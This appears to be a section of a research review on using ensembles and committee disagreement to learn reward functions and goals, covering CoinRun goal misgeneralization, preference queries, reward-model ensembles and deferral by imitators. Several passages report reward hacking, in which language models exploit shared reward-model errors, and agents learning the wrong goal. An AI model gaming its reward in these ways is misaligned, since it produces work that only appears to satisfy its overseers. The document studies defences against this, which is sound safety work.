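*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an iterative method for learning more varied features from existing data alone. The method succeeded in a test with extreme simplicity bias and could avoid the need for unlabelled data with a suitable share of mismatched examples. A team would still need extra information to choose among the resulting models.

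## Committees for learned rewards and goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. This can produce goal misgeneralization, as when a robot learned to walk to grass instead of cows.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places in the test levels, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the right end.

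It is hard to count how often the agent pursued the wrong goal, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and compared the agent with a program that chose at random between three rightward moves. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels and the program in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and obstacles, so most of its successes were probably accidents.

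Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent walked through it all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "go right". But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Comparing the policy with the critic would have revealed a disagreement at the wall, because they had learned different goals, but neither goal was to get the coin.

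Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Varying the goal's position was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at varying positions within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

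### How a goal differs from a label

A single picture of a cow on sand makes the animal and background rules disagree, but two goals can lead to the same actions for many steps. An agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right end both move right while the coin lies ahead. Their actions differ only once they reach the coin's position, and whether they reach it depends on their earlier actions.

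Comparing the rewards that two models predict can also be misleading. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so two models can predict different rewards even when the same behaviour is best under both. The predictions can also differ only once it is too late to change course. Suppose one model rewards reaching the coin and the other rewards reaching the right end, and just past the coin is a drop that the agent can't climb back up. If the agent runs past the coin, both models predict no reward until it reaches the end, when it can no longer go back. Comparing the best actions under each goal would reveal the conflict before the drop.

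A wrong action can also lead to further mistakes. A learner with a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each of 100 steps makes 0.1 errors on average if errors don't affect later steps, but about 5 if the first error leads to situations in which every later action is wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that earlier theorists dealt with such errors by assuming that the environment restarts after each attempt. They compare this to giving a driving agent a new car after every crash. In query by committee, by contrast, the learner's provisional answers have no consequences, so it can safely wait for a label.

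### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

A person can give feedback about a goal by comparing two examples of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train agents without giving them the true reward. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts and learns to maximize a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better clip in each pair.
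3. An ensemble of three reward models learns to predict these choices.

If a model predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for two clips, its probability that the person will choose the first is e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂). The system draws ten times as many pairs as the person will see and keeps those for which the three models' probabilities have the highest variance.

The robot from the first section earned its reward by reaching cows that stood on grass. Suppose two of its reward models have learned to reward reaching grass and the third to reward reaching a cow. One clip shows the robot reaching a cow on sand, and another shows it reaching an empty patch of grass. If the models give the first clip probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 of being preferred, the variance is 0.14, so the system would probably show this pair to a person. For clips in which the cow stands on grass, the models agree and the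 variance is about zero. But the clips come from the robot's own behaviour, so if it always walks to the grass, no clip will show it reaching a cow on sand.

Christiano and colleagues compared these queries with random ones on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. A program that knew the true reward judged 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They report that choosing queries by disagreement worsened performance in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarize the results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks.

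The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward models captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour later changed. As a result, in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Later comparisons with random queries also give mixed results. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 pairs of behaviours in a maze. When 15 pairs were chosen from one person's 100, random choice did slightly better than ensemble disagreement. Disagreement did slightly better than random choice when the pairs came from all 600, and consistently outperformed it on the much larger full dataset. *LEMUR* (2026) found a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs, but the amount of behaviour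 each query covered mattered significantly more.

### Language reward models with a shared origin

Gleave and Irving asked whether the members of an ensemble of language reward models disagree with one another where the ensemble is wrong. Each model predicted which of two summaries a person would prefer. The models all started as copies of the same pretrained 417-million-parameter language model. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, then trained the whole network on its own random half of the human comparisons.

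In the first experiment, the system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison with the highest variance among the models was not significantly better than choosing at random. Neither were two other strategies, one of which chose the comparison with the least certain prediction.

This could have happened because the disagreement was uninformative or because all the comparisons were about equally useful. To find out which, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from these probabilities, so they could calculate each ensemble's error exactly.

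The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in error. Using different random halves of the data made no significant difference.

The ensemble's average probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning predictions made with 70 per cent confidence were right about 70 per cent of the time. But calibration is not enough to identify which predictions are wrong. For example, a model that is 60 per cent confident in every prediction and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

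Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too alike because they started from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps the models close to that network, but this also limits their disagreement. Tamkin and colleagues found that pretraining helped a single network choose useful queries. That is compatible with this explanation, since pretraining can provide useful features and still make committee members similar. The evidence comes from one task, and Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of models might work better.

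### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble of reward models can also protect against reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce answers that score well because of errors in the reward model. Coste and colleagues used ensembles for this purpose in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One cautious way to combine the scores is to take the lowest, as the table shows for three invented answers.

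| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploits an error in two models | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Exploits an error in all three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Taking the mean score ranks the second answer above the good one, and taking the lowest score reverses that order. Neither method detects the third answer, because the models agree on it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that cautious combinations can substantially reduce the harm, particularly when some of the human labels are wrong.

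*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both did better than a single reward model. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, although the study measured how well an ensemble guides a language model, not how well its disagreement predicts its errors.

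Separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds that remained because all the models made similar errors. Such errors may come from human labels. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copies because their accuracy was easy to check. More reward models trained on the same labels would probably have favoured copies too, however different their pretraining.

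Limited computation also restricts how much committee members can differ. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), one approach saves computation by giving a shared network several heads, as DivDis does. Another gives each member its own small set of additional weights, which protected better against reward hacking in one comparison.

A language model's ability to exploit reward models' errors can also help people find them. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two language models to play a game. The first answers a prompt and tries to keep disagreement among the reward models low. The second reads that answer and tries to write an alternative that makes the reward models disagree as much as possible about which is better. People could then label these pairs. Formenti and colleagues cite the 1992 query by committee paper as a source for this use of disagreement.

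If V is the variance of the reward models' predictions for an answer, the second player's best strategy is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(V/τ) and rescale the results to add up to one. τ controls how far the player may move from its original behaviour. With τ = 0.05, the probability of an answer with a variance of 0.14 rises about 16-fold relative to that of an answer with no variance. If all the reward models make the same error on an answer, it gets no such boost.

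In small experiments that used a program instead of human judges, the trained players produced more pairs on which the reward models disagreed strongly and their average prediction was wrong. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may agree on a wrong preference, or disagree while their average is right.

### Deferring when hypotheses differ

All these methods use disagreement to improve a reward model. An agent could also use disagreement while acting, by asking for help whenever its hypotheses recommend different actions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) provided a framework for learners whose actions affect the examples they receive. For each input, the learner must either answer accurately or say that it doesn't know, and many right answers can't make up for a wrong one. When it says it doesn't know, it receives information about the answer.

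When the set of rules is finite and the labels are error-free, a learner can decline to predict wherever the rules that fit all the labels so far disagree. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner chose their queries this way. But avoiding every mistake can require many labels. If there are 100 possible thresholds and the inputs arrive in order from the lowest, each label may eliminate only one threshold, so the learner may need 99 labels. A learner that always predicts with the majority of the remaining thresholds makes at most six mistakes.

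*Reliable prediction*, an AI alignment article, applies this idea to predicting a person's answers. The system would answer for the person only where it predicts that its answers will be reliable, and would otherwise collect more data. The article warns that a learner free to choose its own questions may choose "weird" ones that provide little information. Baum and Lang's experiment with constructed characters also showed this problem.

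Cohen and colleagues developed this approach for an agent that imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator. The imitator assigns a probability, or weight, to each of many models of the demonstrator and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
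2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability. With the remaining probability, let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose a robot imitates a person who walks to cows. The robot keeps two models of the person's goal, one in which the person is walking to cows and one in which they are walking to grass.

| | Cow on grass to the left | Cow on sand to the left, grass to the right |
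|---|---|---|
| Cow model | left 0.95, right 0.05 | left 0.95, right 0.05 |
| Grass model | left 0.95, right 0.05 | left 0.05, right 0.95 |
| Lowest probabilities | left 0.95, right 0.05 | left 0.05, right 0.05 |
| Chance of asking | 0 | 0.90 |

The robot asks for help in the second field but not in the first, where the models agree. Unpredictable behavior by the person isn't enough to make it ask. If both models gave each direction a probability of 0.5, the lowest probabilities for the two directions would still add up to 1.

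Demonstrations in fields where every cow stands on grass don't change the relative weights of these two models, because both predict the same actions. The cow model therefore remains available, whereas a trained network may never have learned it. But if the grass model has a weight of 0.97 and the cow model 0.03, setting α = 0.05 excludes the cow model, and the robot walks to the grass without asking. Setting α = 0.02 keeps both models.

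### The guarantee and its cost

Let θ be the chance of asking at a given step, A the number of possible actions, and w the true model's weight at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, however long the imitator runs, is at most

A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator may keep asking forever, but its probability of asking must tend to zero. A second theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α/w that the true model stays among the kept models at every step. If it does, the imitator's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's.

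With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, this guarantee allows the sum to be as large as about 5 trillion, and there is up to a 10 per cent chance that the imitator at some point drops the true model.

In practice the imitator can do far better. In a simulated example, it learned the restaurant preferences of a travel agency's three clients from a set of 531,441 possible models. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4 per cent of the approximately 12,300 steps that involved a recommendation. No client left the agency in any run. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

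A further theorem shows that if the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, such as a disaster, the imitator is also unlikely to cause it while the true model remains among those it keeps. The upper limit on the imitator's chance of causing the event falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer. With the same two actions and values of w and α, even the limit for a single step drops below 100 per cent only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is less than about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰. The theorem establishes that some protection exists, but its limits are too weak to certify a real system.

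The theorems also require the true demonstrator to be one of the models, just as query by committee requires the correct rule to be one of its candidates. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. To make it more plausible, they suggest considering every program that runs within a certain time limit and giving shorter programs higher initial weights. The imitator is then computable, but the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length.

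The theorem's limit also grows as the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the true model's starting weight, because α must be smaller than w. If the true model is a 100-bit program with a starting weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is at least on the order of 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰. An initial period of pure demonstration could raise the true model's weight if the other models make different predictions during that period.

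A small ensemble of trained imitators takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which an imitator deferred to the demonstrator when such an ensemble disagreed enough. Menda and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found this imitator more robust. But the theorems do not cover an ensemble with no accurate model of the demonstrator. If every member has learned to walk to the grass, they won't disagree, so the robot won't ask the demonstrator.

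### Tests on learned goals

The closest test of diversify-then-disambiguate on a learned goal is Armstrong and colleagues' own solution to CoinRun. They used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, which shares its name with a method that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025. An agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward, moving mainly to the right. ACE then compared the agent's images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two possible reward functions, one that gave high scores for reaching the right end of the level and one that gave them for reaching the coin.

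A person could then look at one typical image for each function and choose the intended goal. With the coin function selected as its reward, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Trained on the average of both functions | 65.42% |
| Trained on the function a person chose | 71.70% |

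Selecting a function worked better than averaging, as it does for the animal and background rules. However, the standard agent had no extra training on the new levels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second reward function. Armstrong and colleagues also did not train an agent on these levels with the true reward, which would have shown how many of the remaining failures came from difficult levels and how many from the wrong goal. They tested one game, in which they already knew the two competing goals and the agent could explore without doing harm.

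*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes a different approach, training agents to reduce their largest regret, the gap between the reward they earn in a level and the best they could have earned there. If only 1 per cent of training levels have the coin away from the right end, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1 per cent of the average reward. But its regret in one of those levels can be as large as the whole reward, so this objective does not let it neglect them. In simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied levels. These methods need some levels that distinguish the intended goal from the alternative, and a correct reward for those levels.

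*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training procedures and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It does not examine whether disagreement among several agents could reveal a wrong goal.

Committees have therefore rarely been tested directly on learned goals. None of these experiments trains several agents on the ambiguous CoinRun levels and uses their disagreement to decide when to ask a person about the coin. Such a committee might well fail, because Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour across several random seeds. The experiments also don't compare choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random when reward models have learned a wrong goal that fits all the earlier comparisons. Cohen and colleagues' restaurant example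 tests deferral, but its list of models includes the true demonstrator from the start.
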